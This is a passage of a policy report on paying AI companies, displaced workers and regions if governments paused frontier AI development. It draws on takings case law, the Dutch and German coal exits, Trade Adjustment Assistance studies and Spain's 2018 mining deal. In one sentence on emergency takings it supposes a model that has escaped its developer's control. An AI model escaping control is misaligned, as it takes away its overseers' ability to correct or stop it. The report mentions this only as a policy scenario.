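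Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that courts first ask whether a regulation eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. If it does, the government normally has to pay. A pause that let companies keep selling their existing models would not come close to meeting this test. The rule might help a start-up that had a half-trained model and nothing to sell, or the owners of a superintelligent system that Sanders and Casar's new department ordered destroyed. However, the leading case, *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), concerned land, and the Supreme Court remarked in it that owners of other property should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. No court has decided whether the rule covers a trained AI model.

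A lot depends on what counts as the property. If an unreleased model accounts for $15 billion of a company worth $100 billion, a ban on releasing it destroys all of the model's value but only 15% of the company's. Companies would argue that the property is the model, and the government would argue that it is the whole company.

When some value survives, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal lost its bid to build an office tower above it. The first is how much value the owner loses. Courts have tolerated very large losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles ban a brickyard from a residential area, although this cut the value of the land from about $800,000 to $60,000. The second is whether the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested. The companies' own promises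 to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards would count against them, while official encouragement to build would count in their favor. The third is the "character" of the government's action, which Musser calls often mysterious. A rule that applied to every developer would look like ordinary regulation, but one written to cover only two or three companies might not.

The closest precedent for a temporary halt is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Officials had banned most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they planned how to protect the water. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, even if the owner can't use the land at all during it, and that courts should weigh the *Penn Central* factors. It added that bans of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

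That helps a government planning a pause, but the Court reasoned that land regains its value once a ban is lifted. An AI model withheld for 32 months could be worthless by the end, especially if foreign developers had continued. A company could argue that a temporary ban had caused a permanent loss, and nobody knows how a court would respond. Sanders' data center moratorium, which has no end date, would also be harder to defend as temporary.

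Trade secrets raise a separate compensation problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides under a law that promised secrecy, and the government could not use that data to approve competitors' products without compensation. Inspections to enforce a pause might reveal AI companies' secrets, and any duty to publish research would, though a pause alone would not. AI companies are unusually exposed because trade secrecy is often the only legal protection for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

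Musser suggests ways to reduce the risk. The government can decline to promise secrecy when companies submit information in return for a license, though some scholars think this would be unconstitutional too. It can also set up arbitration to value a secret, as the pesticide law did. A federal appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, because the law gave them no way to claim compensation. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar argument against a California law on training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block that law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any real secret, and xAI appealed.

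Under some exceptions, the government owes nothing. It can destroy property in an emergency, as the US Army did when it blew up oil depots in Manila in 1941 before the Japanese arrived. It also has more freedom when it is protecting public health or stopping one owner from harming others, which helps to explain the brickyard case. A pause declared after a model had escaped its developer's control would fit the emergency exception fairly well. A precautionary pause would fit less well, because experts dispute forecasts of an AI catastrophe, whereas brick dust is a visible harm. A court would have to decide how far to trust the government's view of the risk, and no court has faced that question for AI.

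A short pause that applied to everyone would probably cost the US government little or nothing in court. Companies would have stronger claims if the government made their secrets public, destroyed their systems or imposed a ban with no end date. Those claims would belong to the company that owned the property, and a shareholder whose stock fell with the rest of the market would have no claim.

### Notice instead of money: the Dutch coal exit

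Many treaties also let foreign investors bring a claim against a government before an international arbitration panel, as Vattenfall did over its German reactors.

In 2019 the Netherlands banned burning coal for electricity from 2030. It paid Vattenfall €52.5 million for an old plant in Amsterdam that had to close almost immediately. Owners of the newest plants got no money for closing, but had ten years' notice and could switch to other fuels. The German company RWE, whose Eemshaven plant had opened only in 2015, claimed about €1.4 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. Uniper, also German, brought a similar claim.

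Neither claim produced an award. Uniper agreed to drop its case when the German government rescued it from collapse in 2022. That November a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands owed the companies nothing, because they had enough time to adapt and could have foreseen such measures when they built the plants. RWE abandoned its arbitration after Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2023 that investors from one EU country could not bring such claims against another.

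RWE secured €2.6 billion for German plants that mostly dated from the 1960s and 1970s, but nothing for a Dutch plant that was almost new. Much of the difference is due to politics and bargaining. But the Dutch approach also shows that a long notice period can replace compensation, because owners can use the time to earn back their investment.

Long notice is much less useful for AI, because companies given ten years' notice of a ban on more capable models would spend those years building them. A government could give long notice of restrictions where a rush to beat the deadline does little harm, such as limits on new buildings, but a limit on training would have to start quickly. Foreign shareholders in AI companies might still try arbitration if the treaties their own countries had signed allowed it.

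### Letting companies keep their customers

Avoiding a loss is usually cheaper than compensating for it. The 70% rule from AI Futures avoids losses for owners because most of a company's computing power goes to serving paying customers. AI Futures assumes that the 25% set aside for published safety research would also advance capabilities a little, about as much as doubling the 5% left for capabilities research would.

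Suppose investors value a company at $500 billion, of which $200 billion is profit expected from the models it already sells and $300 billion is profit expected from future ones. If a restraint delays the future profits by two years and investors discount them at 10% a year, the $300 billion falls to 300 / 1.1² ≈ $248 billion. The company loses $52 billion, or about a tenth of its value. A permanent ban would cost it the full $300 billion. If the company's chips also had to stand idle, it would lose current sales too, and chips with a five-year working life would lose a fifth of it for every idle year.

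Revenue might rise at first. A company that now uses 40% of its computing power for customers would have 70% to sell, and would earn 75% more if prices held. But prices would probably fall, because every competitor would also have more to sell. If they fell by more than about 43%, the company would earn less than before (0.70 × 0.57 ≈ 0.40). Lower prices would partly make up for what customers lose by waiting for better models. A start-up without customers would gain very little from the rule, so it would have a stronger case for compensation than the market leaders.

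Companies could get around the rule by having a friendly customer use the computing power to generate training data and sell it back, so AI Futures would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data. Auditors with the same access as employees, along with protected whistleblowers, would help detect violations. Companies could still stockpile data in advance, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. This weakens the restraint a little, but it is also one way owners would keep making money.

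AI Futures wants companies to publish the safety research because a company has little reason to do secret work on capabilities if its competitors will see the results. But publication could also reveal trade secrets, such as valuable methods, and the company might then demand compensation under *Monsanto*. The proposal would let auditors approve exceptions, for instance for code that reveals how a model is built. Because companies would know before starting the research that they had to publish it, they would find it hard to claim that they had expected secrecy. They could more easily make that claim about older methods revealed in the process. AI Futures suggests starting with a smaller share, perhaps 5%, and raising it once the rules work, which would also keep early legal claims small.

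### How large a cash buyout would be

The German lignite and nuclear payments and the tobacco buyout total less than $20 billion. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centers, equipment, energy and long leases. Refunding all of it would cost over 300 times as much as the tobacco buyout.

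No sensible scheme would refund all of it, since most of these data centers would keep earning money under a restraint like AI Futures'. The total also includes money the companies have not spent yet and might be able to save. But if a restraint destroyed even a tenth of the value, full compensation would cost $300 billion, about 31 times the cost of the tobacco buyout. That figure excludes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop AI models and mostly rent their computing power, and whose value depends far more on future profits.

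A rich country could afford such a sum. Britain's payment in 1833 was almost 40% of its annual budget, and the same share of US federal spending, now around $7 trillion a year, would be $2.8 trillion. But Congress would be giving hundreds of billions of taxpayers' dollars to some of the richest companies in the world, and few members would probably vote for that.

The tobacco levy suggests a way to fund compensation without taxpayers' money. Companies that kept selling AI services during a restraint would pay a charge on their sales, and the money would go to those with the largest losses, such as start-ups and the owners of half-built data centers. Established companies might accept this because a restraint would protect them from competition from newer models. However, the charge could not fully compensate AI shareholders as a group, because they would be paying themselves.

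### Should companies be paid for stopping a danger they created?

If training a more capable model puts everyone at risk, one can argue that the company has been imposing that risk on the public without paying for it, and should no more be compensated for stopping than a factory ordered to stop poisoning a river. On this view, the £20 million Parliament paid to slave owners is a precedent to avoid, because the people they had enslaved received nothing. A law that paid AI shareholders but ignored people who had already lost their jobs to AI would repeat that pattern, though on a much smaller moral scale.

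The comparison with slavery is limited because slavery was wrong regardless of its consequences. If training an AI model is wrong, it is because of what it might lead to, and informed people disagree about how likely that is. AI companies have also been acting legally, often with their governments' enthusiastic support. Pension funds own many of their shares, and the funds' members had no say in what the companies built.

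These points support paying for some losses and not others. A company that built a data center because officials asked for one has a fair claim to the part of the cost it can't recover, much like the German nuclear companies that invested in the winter of 2010. A company has a far weaker claim to the profits it would have made from a more dangerous model. Paying for those lost profits would also reward the wrong companies, since the largest payment would go to whichever one had the most convincing plan to build superintelligence first.

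A government might still have to pay more than is fair to a company that can block a slowdown. If so, it could at least explain why and keep the extra money separate from compensation for real losses, so that the next company to ask can't cite the extra payment as the standard rate.

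## Helping displaced workers: the record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

An electrician who loses work on a halted data center owns no plant or patent that the government could buy, and US takings law provides no compensation for a lost job. Congress has still tried to compensate workers who lost their jobs because of a policy that benefited the country as a whole. For 60 years, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered income support and retraining to Americans who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The government wanted freer trade, and it intended TAA both to help the workers harmed by that policy and to reduce their opposition to it.

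### From petition to payment

A claim began with a petition to the Department of Labor. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) found that groups of three or more workers filed 38% of petitions, employers 36%, and unions and state job centers 13% each. An investigator in Washington then decided whether trade had caused the job losses. Under the rules in force from 2002, the employer had to have lost sales to imports, moved production abroad, or been a supplier or customer of a firm that had done either. Investigators could subpoena confidential company records and usually decided within 60 days.

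An approved petition covered anyone who lost a job at the plant from as early as a year before the petition was filed until two years after the decision, even if someone else had filed it.

Workers first drew ordinary unemployment insurance, which lasts 26 weeks in most states. TAA then continued the weekly payments, for up to 130 weeks in its later versions, normally only if the worker was in training, which it also paid for. From 2001 to 2016, the typical recipient got about $15,000 a year in income support and $7,500 a year toward training.

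Workers aged 50 or over could instead choose wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. TAA paid half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total, and only if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year and reach the maximum after two years. A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $36,000 would get $1,000 a month and reach it after ten months.

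### From 1962 to 2026

David McDonald, the president of the steelworkers' union, proposed such a program in 1954 as a member of a government commission, which voted it down 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy took up the idea as a senator and made it law as president in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984) describes the program as part of a package to secure labor's support for the next round of international trade negotiations.

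Labor got very little in return at first. Workers had to show that imports caused by a trade agreement were the major reason they had lost their jobs, and the commission in charge interpreted even that strict rule narrowly. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026), a history written with job losses from AI in mind, reports that for more than six years the commission approved none of the 26 applications it received. The first workers qualified in November 1969.

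Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. After nearly 700,000 qualified in 1980 alone, President Reagan persuaded Congress to cut the payments. His administration also applied the test much more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Later Congresses expanded the program again, notably in 2009, when service workers became eligible for the first time. About 280,000 people qualified in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980.

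Several of these expansions, including those of 1974 and 2002, helped win votes for a trade bill. TAA therefore had powerful supporters when a president needed such a bill, but was vulnerable when trade deals stalled. Its full authorization expired in mid-2021. A narrower version lasted one more year, and Congress then let the program lapse.

TAA still exists in 2026, but only for people who qualified before July 2022. The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* explains that the department no longer investigates new petitions but must keep paying for training, because workers under an approved petition have a lifetime right to it. For example, the 1,200 people who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016 can still enroll. Annual funding fell from $466 million in 2023 to $29 million in 2024. In fiscal 2025, the department distributed $23,300 for wage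 insurance nationwide.

In March 2026, House Democrats introduced a bill to revive the program. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the Ways and Means Committee. It will expire in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it.

### Did retraining pay off?

The government's own evaluation was discouraging. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, studied manufacturing workers in 26 states who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. They matched TAA participants with similar people from the same areas who claimed only unemployment insurance, and followed both groups for four years.

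TAA participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, compared with 6 for the comparison group, and 51% earned a credential, compared with 21%. But in the fourth year they earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group, and their total income over the four years was also lower, even counting the TAA payments. Only 37% of those who had trained for a particular occupation were working in it. Leibenluft reports that the evaluators put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, leaving out any benefit from making free-trade measures easier to pass.

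Hyman reached a much more favorable conclusion by using the way the department assigned petitions. Supervisors gave each one to an investigator more or less by chance, and some investigators approved far more than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their skills or prospects. Hyman compared such groups, using records of about 300,000 workers.

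Workers who took up Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lost roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without it. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, TAA also made people more likely to move and to change industry. The yearly earnings advantage shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year, but it shrank only in states where training courses were short, which suggests that those courses taught skills that soon went out of date.

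In both studies, training costs workers money at first. The later results differ, partly because the studies cover different years. Most of Schochet and colleagues' comparison group went back to work before the 2008 recession, while many trainees finished their courses during it. The four-year follow-up may also have been too short for the training to pay off. Hyman's data run from 1990 to 2011, so a single recession affects the results less.

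The results also depend on the comparison group. TAA probably attracted people who were struggling to find work, since someone who found a new job within a month had no need for two years of retraining. Schochet and colleagues matched participants on many characteristics but acknowledge that unseen differences could remain. When they compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment insurance, TAA appeared to raise employment in the final quarter and had no effect on earnings. They treat that result as the most favorable plausible estimate, since the prospect of TAA may lead people to stay unemployed longer.

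Hyman's method deals better with this problem, so his result deserves more weight. But it measures the effect on borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would refuse, and workers more clearly harmed by trade may respond differently. His sample is also mainly people from stand-alone factories who earned less than $50,000 a year. For the program as a whole, he estimates an annual return of between 0% and 9.1%. He considers this a lower bound, though a return near 0% would be a poor result.

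### Wage insurance

The evidence for wage insurance is stronger. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with people who lost them just after, since eligibility for wage insurance began at 50. The two groups should be almost identical otherwise. However, disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove this effect, the researchers subtracted the difference between the same two age groups among workers whose TAA petitions had failed.

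Eligibility for the insurance raised workers' chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, not counting the insurance payments, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more than those just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. Most of the gain came from spending about four months less out of work. The researchers found no sign that people had rushed into worse jobs.

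The government also saved money overall, because the extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment insurance together exceeded the cost of the payments. This might not hold for a much larger program, because subsidized workers could take jobs that others would have filled.

Small rules, such as a deadline for finding work, can ruin a scheme that replaces part of workers' lost wages. A Canadian trial paid 75% of lost wages, compared with TAA's 50%, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks. Few did, and the effects were modest. The American pilot had a similar deadline and also attracted few people. After Congress dropped the deadline in 2009, over 40% of the eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks.

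### How much of the loss did TAA cover?

From 2009 to 2022, TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each, including the cost of training. A worker who lost a job paying $40,000 a year would have earned $160,000 from it over four years. If that worker instead earned $68,630 over that time, like the workers in the wage insurance study who were just too young to qualify, the loss would be about $91,000. Average TAA spending would cover 30% of that loss, and the typical effect of eligibility for wage insurance, an extra $18,000 in earnings, would cover 20%. This comparison is rough because it ignores ordinary unemployment insurance and losses after the fourth year, which can be large, and because some people in their fifties stop work by choice.

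Most people who lost their jobs to trade got nothing from TAA. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Schochet and colleagues found that only about half of covered workers received any significant service.

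So TAA fell far short of full compensation. Its record shows that losers may receive little of the hypothetical payment in the Kaldor–Hicks test, even when a government sets up a program to pay them.

### Did assistance reduce opposition to trade?

A program that fails to compensate workers can still serve as a side payment that reduces political opposition. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists three goals for TAA: to ease workers' transition, compensate them, and "bleed political pressure for protectionism."

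Presidents used TAA as a substitute for protection from imports. In 1976, American shoemakers asked for such protection, and five of the six members of the US International Trade Commission recommended some. President Ford refused and offered the industry's workers TAA instead (Kim and Pelc 2021, *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*). By the 1970s, unions were calling the program "burial insurance" and putting more effort into keeping jobs than into improving the aid for those who had lost them.

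Voters may have been more responsive. The political scientist Yotam Margalit (2011) studied the 2004 presidential election, using TAA applications to measure how many jobs each area had lost to trade. According to Leibenluft, voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, and the effect was larger where officials had rejected a greater share of applicants. Margalit checked that this wasn't simply because officials rejected more claims in Democratic areas.

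Margalit took this as evidence that compensation can protect politicians who support trade. It could also mean that people who ask for promised help and don't get it are angrier than people who were never promised any. A government that announced aid for workers hurt by an AI restraint and then turned most of them away could face more opposition than if it had offered nothing.

Using 25 years of data, Kim and Pelc found that counties with a history of successful TAA petitions made fewer requests for tariffs against unfairly cheap imports, even after allowing for how hard trade had hit them. The same was true within the steel industry, which often requests such tariffs. Rejected petitions had no such effect. In *Trump and trade*, Ritchie and You (2021) found that places that received more assistance supported Donald Trump, who campaigned against globalization, less in both the 2016 primaries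 and the general election. Leibenluft calls that effect modest.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors free trade, doubts that TAA won much support for freer trade. It points out that Kim and Pelc counted only one kind of tariff, and that their finding may not extend to politicians. In Congress, 70% of the legislators who voted against freer trade also voted for more TAA spending, while supporters of freer trade split evenly. Many opponents thus secured aid for their constituents while still voting against freer trade. Cato also argues that a special program for trade leads voters to blame trade for job losses that mostly have other causes.

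Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, studied the years from 1990 to 2007 and found that compensation cost incumbents votes in areas that trade had barely affected. They argue that the payments alerted voters there to the costs of globalization. Voters in a town that has just lost its main factory already know about those costs, so a program for displaced workers wouldn't alert them to anything new.

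These studies suggest that paying workers can reduce opposition somewhat where losses are heavy and most claims succeed. None of them shows that TAA changed the outcome of a national fight over trade, and protectionism returned to American politics while the program was still running. For AI, this evidence supports concentrating aid on places that would lose a lot of construction or manufacturing work, rather than advertising small payments across the country.

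### Which workers would an AI restraint resemble?

Workers who build data centers or make equipment for them would most resemble the workers TAA has already served. They may work for a transformer factory in a small town, or for a contractor whose main customer has just stopped building. TAA's rule for suppliers and customers would help reach them, since many would work for firms that the restraint didn't directly apply to.

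The best help for displaced workers would depend on how long the restraint was likely to last. If it lasted a year, an electrician who began a two-year course would still be in class when the old job came back. Wage insurance would let the electrician take a lower-paid job until then. After a permanent ban, longer training would make more sense, at least for younger workers. Older participants in Schochet and colleagues' study earned less than their comparison group throughout the study's four years.

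Choosing what to teach displaced workers would be harder than it was for trade. Between 2001 and 2007, the occupations TAA trainees most often aimed for included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. Slowing AI would still leave such jobs exposed to the AI that already exists. Wage insurance avoids this problem because officials don't have to predict which occupations will last.

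AI researchers and engineers are a poor fit for the program. There are few of them, they are well paid, and many could move to work on safety, existing products or ordinary software. TAA's $50,000 limit on pay in the new job would exclude nearly all of them. Without limits, an engineer whose pay fell from $400,000 to $250,000 would collect $75,000 a year, more than many of the taxpayers funding it earn. Leibenluft similarly objects to programs for people who lose their jobs to AI, because it would be perverse to treat a well-paid professional far more generously than a low-wage worker who lost a job for another reason. Ordinary unemployment insurance is probably enough for most AI staff, and any payment to win their consent should be decided separately.

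### Proving that the restraint cost the job

TAA investigators could check a factory's sales against import figures, yet a worker's chances of approval still depended on which investigator handled the case. For many AI jobs, investigators would have less to check. The cause is clear if the government halts a half-built data center and the contractor lays off 800 people. But if a company cancels a site it had planned for 2028, the cause may be the restraint, high interest rates or a shortage of electricity. The electricians it would have hired never had the job, so a program for people who lose jobs wouldn't cover them.

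Companies would have their own reasons to blame the restraint for layoffs. Hyman notes that an employer whose plant had qualified for TAA might lay off more workers, knowing that the government would look after them. An AI company that had planned to cut staff anyway could likewise blame the restraint so that its workers would receive aid.

The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed opening TAA to people who lose their jobs to technology or to major changes in government policy. For policy changes, a trigger tied to the new policy would establish eligibility, so workers wouldn't have to prove the cause case by case. A law restraining AI could similarly list the halted sites and their main suppliers, and cover everyone who lost a job there during a set period.

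Such a rule would pay some people who would have lost their jobs anyway. If a fifth of the money went to them, that would seem tolerable compared with the record of 1981 and 1982, when strict officials rejected more than 85% of claims. The rule would also get help to workers much faster, and the Department of Labor reports that workers do better when they start training soon after losing their jobs.

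Leibenluft would go further and give most of the help to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with a smaller supplement for those whom a particular shock hits unusually hard. Nobody would need to prove that an AI restraint had cost them a job to get basic support. This would be expensive and, as a side payment, inefficient, since most of the money would go to people who don't object to the restraint. But the program would have many more beneficiaries to defend it, and it wouldn't depend on Congress needing votes for the next AI bill.

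## Rebuilding regional economies: the record of coal transition funds

A miner whose severance pay replaces all lost wages can still end up poorer, because the miner's house may lose much of its value when the mine closes. Suppose its value falls from €200,000 to €140,000. The retired teacher next door loses the same €60,000 but gets no severance. The town loses the mine's taxes at about the same time, and the machine shop that repaired its conveyor belts loses its main customer. If the town then closes a school, more families leave and house prices fall again. Programs like Trade Adjustment Assistance pay people who have lost a job, so they don't cover most of these losses.

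*Kohleausstiegsförderung* (Holtemöller, Schmidt and Titze, 2025) describes a simulation of Germany's coal exit without any regional aid. The simulation covers suppliers as well as mines and power plants. Output in Lusatia, a lignite-mining region on the Polish border, would be about 2.3% lower than if coal had continued. The loss would be 1.4% in the Rhineland and 0.5% in the central German coal region around Leipzig. Investment would fall much more, and in Lusatia it would be over 11% lower in 2040. These are averages for whole regions, so a village beside a mine could lose far more.

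Cash lets a family move to where the jobs are, which is one argument for helping people rather than places. But each family that leaves makes things worse for those who stay, who are often older and own their homes. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino 2023) cites surveys in the United States and India in which people in coal regions preferred spending on the whole community to money for displaced workers alone. It also cites research suggesting that public goods feel less like a bribe than cash does. The South African coal workers and residents mentioned earlier mostly wanted cash, perhaps because they didn't trust their government to build anything.

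### Germany's €41 billion

A German law in force since August 2020 sets aside up to €41.09 billion for coal regions through 2038. Three lignite regions can receive up to €40 billion of this. The rest is for a former lignite area around Helmstedt and struggling areas with hard-coal plants. Plant owners receive separate compensation, and older workers can claim an allowance until they retire.

The €41 billion funds projects, and none of it is paid directly to households. State governments choose projects worth up to €15.09 billion, many of them proposed by towns. Federal officials check beforehand that each one fits one of nine purposes, which range from business sites and broadband to tourism and nature conservation. The federal government spends the other €26 billion on projects such as research institutes, railways, roads and moving federal offices to the regions. A committee of federal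 and state officials has to approve these projects unanimously.

The money has moved slowly. According to Bundesregierung (2025), the federal government's progress report to parliament, officials had confirmed 395 state projects in the lignite regions by the end of 2024, worth about €7 billion. The states had begun 225 of them, worth €2.6 billion, and finished 16, worth €18 million. Confirmation didn't guarantee that a town would get its project. Brandenburg dropped several projects that the federal government had confirmed, and Saxony-Anhalt had submitted projects worth more than twice its budget for the period to 2026.

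Holtemöller and colleagues put total spending on state and federal projects by the end of 2024 at €2.2 billion, or 5.5% of the budget. If the government had spread the money evenly over the years, it would have spent about €10.8 billion by then. When the research institute IWH launched a public database in April 2026, its data also ended with 2024 (*Neue Datenbank zu Kohlemilliarden*, 2026).

Part of the delay arises because most of the approved money is for transport links and research, including a new medical university in Cottbus, the largest city in Lusatia's Brandenburg half. These projects take years to build, and the evaluators expect effects on the regions only in the medium to long term. Unemployment has risen in every lignite region since 2019, but it has also risen in Germany as a whole, so the figures can't be used to judge whether the aid is working. Employers take much longer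 to fill vacancies than before the program began, and young adults are still moving away, so the evaluators want more of the money to go toward training and attracting workers. This may become much of the fund's work, although people expected it to replace lost jobs.

Five districts, including Cottbus, have received 57% of the approved money. Holtemöller and colleagues defend this because they think funds should go where they will have the greatest effect. That makes sense for an investment program but is a problem for compensation, because the places that can use money best aren't always those that lose most. In October 2026 MOZ's *Boomtown in der Lausitz* reported that most of the more than €10 billion in aid for Lusatia was going to Cottbus. Lausitzer Rundschau's *Mittelstand in der Lausitz* reports that the transition has brought new industry and thousands of jobs, but that many local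 firms have hardly benefited.

Small towns also struggle to claim their share. *Kommunen im Strukturwandel* (Meyer, Milbert and colleagues, 2025), a survey of municipalities in the coal regions, recommends simpler grant procedures and help for towns short of staff and money.

Governments have started to adjust how the money is spent. States can now settle bills for projects up to three years after a funding period ends, as long as the projects began during it. In 2026 the Rhineland also gained more flexibility in spending about €5.18 billion (Berger, *Bund ändert Förderrichtlinien fürs Rheinische Revier*). Saxony plans to target its coal money more precisely in two Lusatian districts (Lausitzer Rundschau, *Strukturwandel in der Lausitz*). But the federal government has been late in checking how workers are faring. The coal-exit law requires it to review the social effects regularly. *Soziale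 Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg* (Böttger, Wissler et al., 2026), a question to the government from the opposition party Die Linke, points out that it missed both the August 2022 and the August 2026 deadlines.

### The EU Just Transition Fund

The European Union created its own Just Transition Fund, worth €19.3 billion, for regions that depend on fossil fuels or heavily polluting industry. National and regional authorities receive the money after agreeing with the European Commission on a plan for each region. They can spend it on small businesses, retraining and cleaning up old industrial land, among other things, but not on fossil fuels or nuclear power. A country that hasn't committed to the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050 can use only half of its share.

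Earlier EU programs for coal regions give some reason for caution. According to Balkan Green Energy News, EU auditors who examined spending from 2014 to 2020 found that investments from the main regional fund had created few jobs compared with the number of unemployed people. Laid-off workers in most of these regions faced a fairly healthy labor market, and the EU had helped pay for training courses. But the auditors found no data on how many of these workers had taken part, so they could not tell whether the courses had made any difference.

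### Spain's 2018 agreement

Spain's scheme was far smaller. When Pedro Sánchez became prime minister in June 2018, the country's coal mines depended on state subsidies, which a 2010 EU decision allowed only if uncompetitive mines closed by the end of 2018. His Socialist government negotiated for six weeks with unions, mining companies and regional governments. In October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019 and to spend €250 million in the affected municipalities between 2019 and 2027.

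An estimated 1,677 miners and subcontractors were due to lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger ones would get €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year of service, and retraining for green industries. Municipalities would get money to attract businesses and restore land damaged by mining. Union and company negotiators told Bolet and colleagues that they would have preferred the mines to close more slowly but respected the minister, Teresa Ribera, for being honest about the date.

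The €250 million comes to about €149,000 for each lost job. Lusatia's share of the German aid is more than €10 billion, or over €600,000 for each of the roughly 16,000 jobs that Clean Energy Wire counted as dependent on coal. The two job counts may not cover the same kinds of work, but the German aid per job is so much larger that the amount of money can't explain why the Spanish policy was received so differently.

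### Did the Spanish agreement win votes?

Sánchez called an election for April 2019, six months after the agreement. Bolet and colleagues compared 108 mining municipalities covered by the agreement with 416 others in the same three provinces, Asturias, León and Teruel. Mining towns have long leaned toward the Socialists, so they compared how much the party's vote share in each group had changed since the elections of 2008, 2011, 2015 and 2016. If its share had risen by 5 points in the comparison towns and 6.8 points in the mining towns, for example, they would attribute the extra 1.8 points to the agreement.

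The extra 1.8 points is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.1 points. The gap between the two groups of towns had been steady before 2019, which makes it more plausible that the agreement caused the change. The estimate barely changed when the researchers adjusted for differences in population, education, unemployment and migration, and the results were similar when they compared the mining towns with the whole of Spain. The party's gains were also slightly larger closer to the mines.

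The gain of 1.8 points is notable because it came while the government was closing the main local industry. Earlier research found that the governing party's vote fell by 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where a company had moved jobs abroad. Without the deal, the Socialists might well have lost votes over the mine closures too.

Bolet and colleagues then asked why the agreement had worked. The Socialists' vote did not rise most where miners made up the largest share of the population, as it should have if voters were simply rewarding the party for severance pay and pensions. The party gained about 1.8 points more in the mining towns of Asturias than in those of León and Teruel. In Asturias, 31% of workers in the mining sector belonged to a union, compared with about 20% in León and 19% in Teruel. Unions had held local meetings to explain the deal, and coal union representatives publicly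 endorsed the Socialists shortly before the election. Interviews with 11 negotiators and local observers suggested that plans to redevelop the towns also mattered.

The evidence about unions is much weaker than the main result. It rests on comparing one province with two others, so anything else that helped the Socialists in the mining towns of Asturias that year would look like an effect of union membership. Bolet and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They also had results only for whole municipalities, not individual voters, and can't rule out that campaigns or media coverage changed differently in mining towns than elsewhere.

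The election also took place eight months before the deadline for closing the mines, and most of the money was for later years. So the study shows that a promise won votes, but not whether people remained satisfied once the mines had closed.

### Protest votes in German coal regions

Germany's federal cabinet also made its promise shortly before an election, confirming €20 billion for Lusatia's transition in 2019, according to RIFS (2019), a commentary by a researcher at a sustainability institute in Potsdam. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that opposes the coal exit, came first in all seven of the region's counties. Five years later it won 39.3% in local elections in Spremberg, a Lusatian town beside a large lignite plant. The mayor told AFP that most residents had grudgingly accepted the closure plan, while the local AfD leader called the end of lignite one of the main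 reasons people voted for his party (The Local, *Proud of our tradition*, 2024).

These results don't prove that the money failed, because they aren't a comparison like the Spanish one. In 2025 the AfD was the strongest party in nearly every eastern German district, as the economic research institute DIW notes, including many with no coal. The aid could have reduced the party's vote in Lusatia even if the party won every county there.

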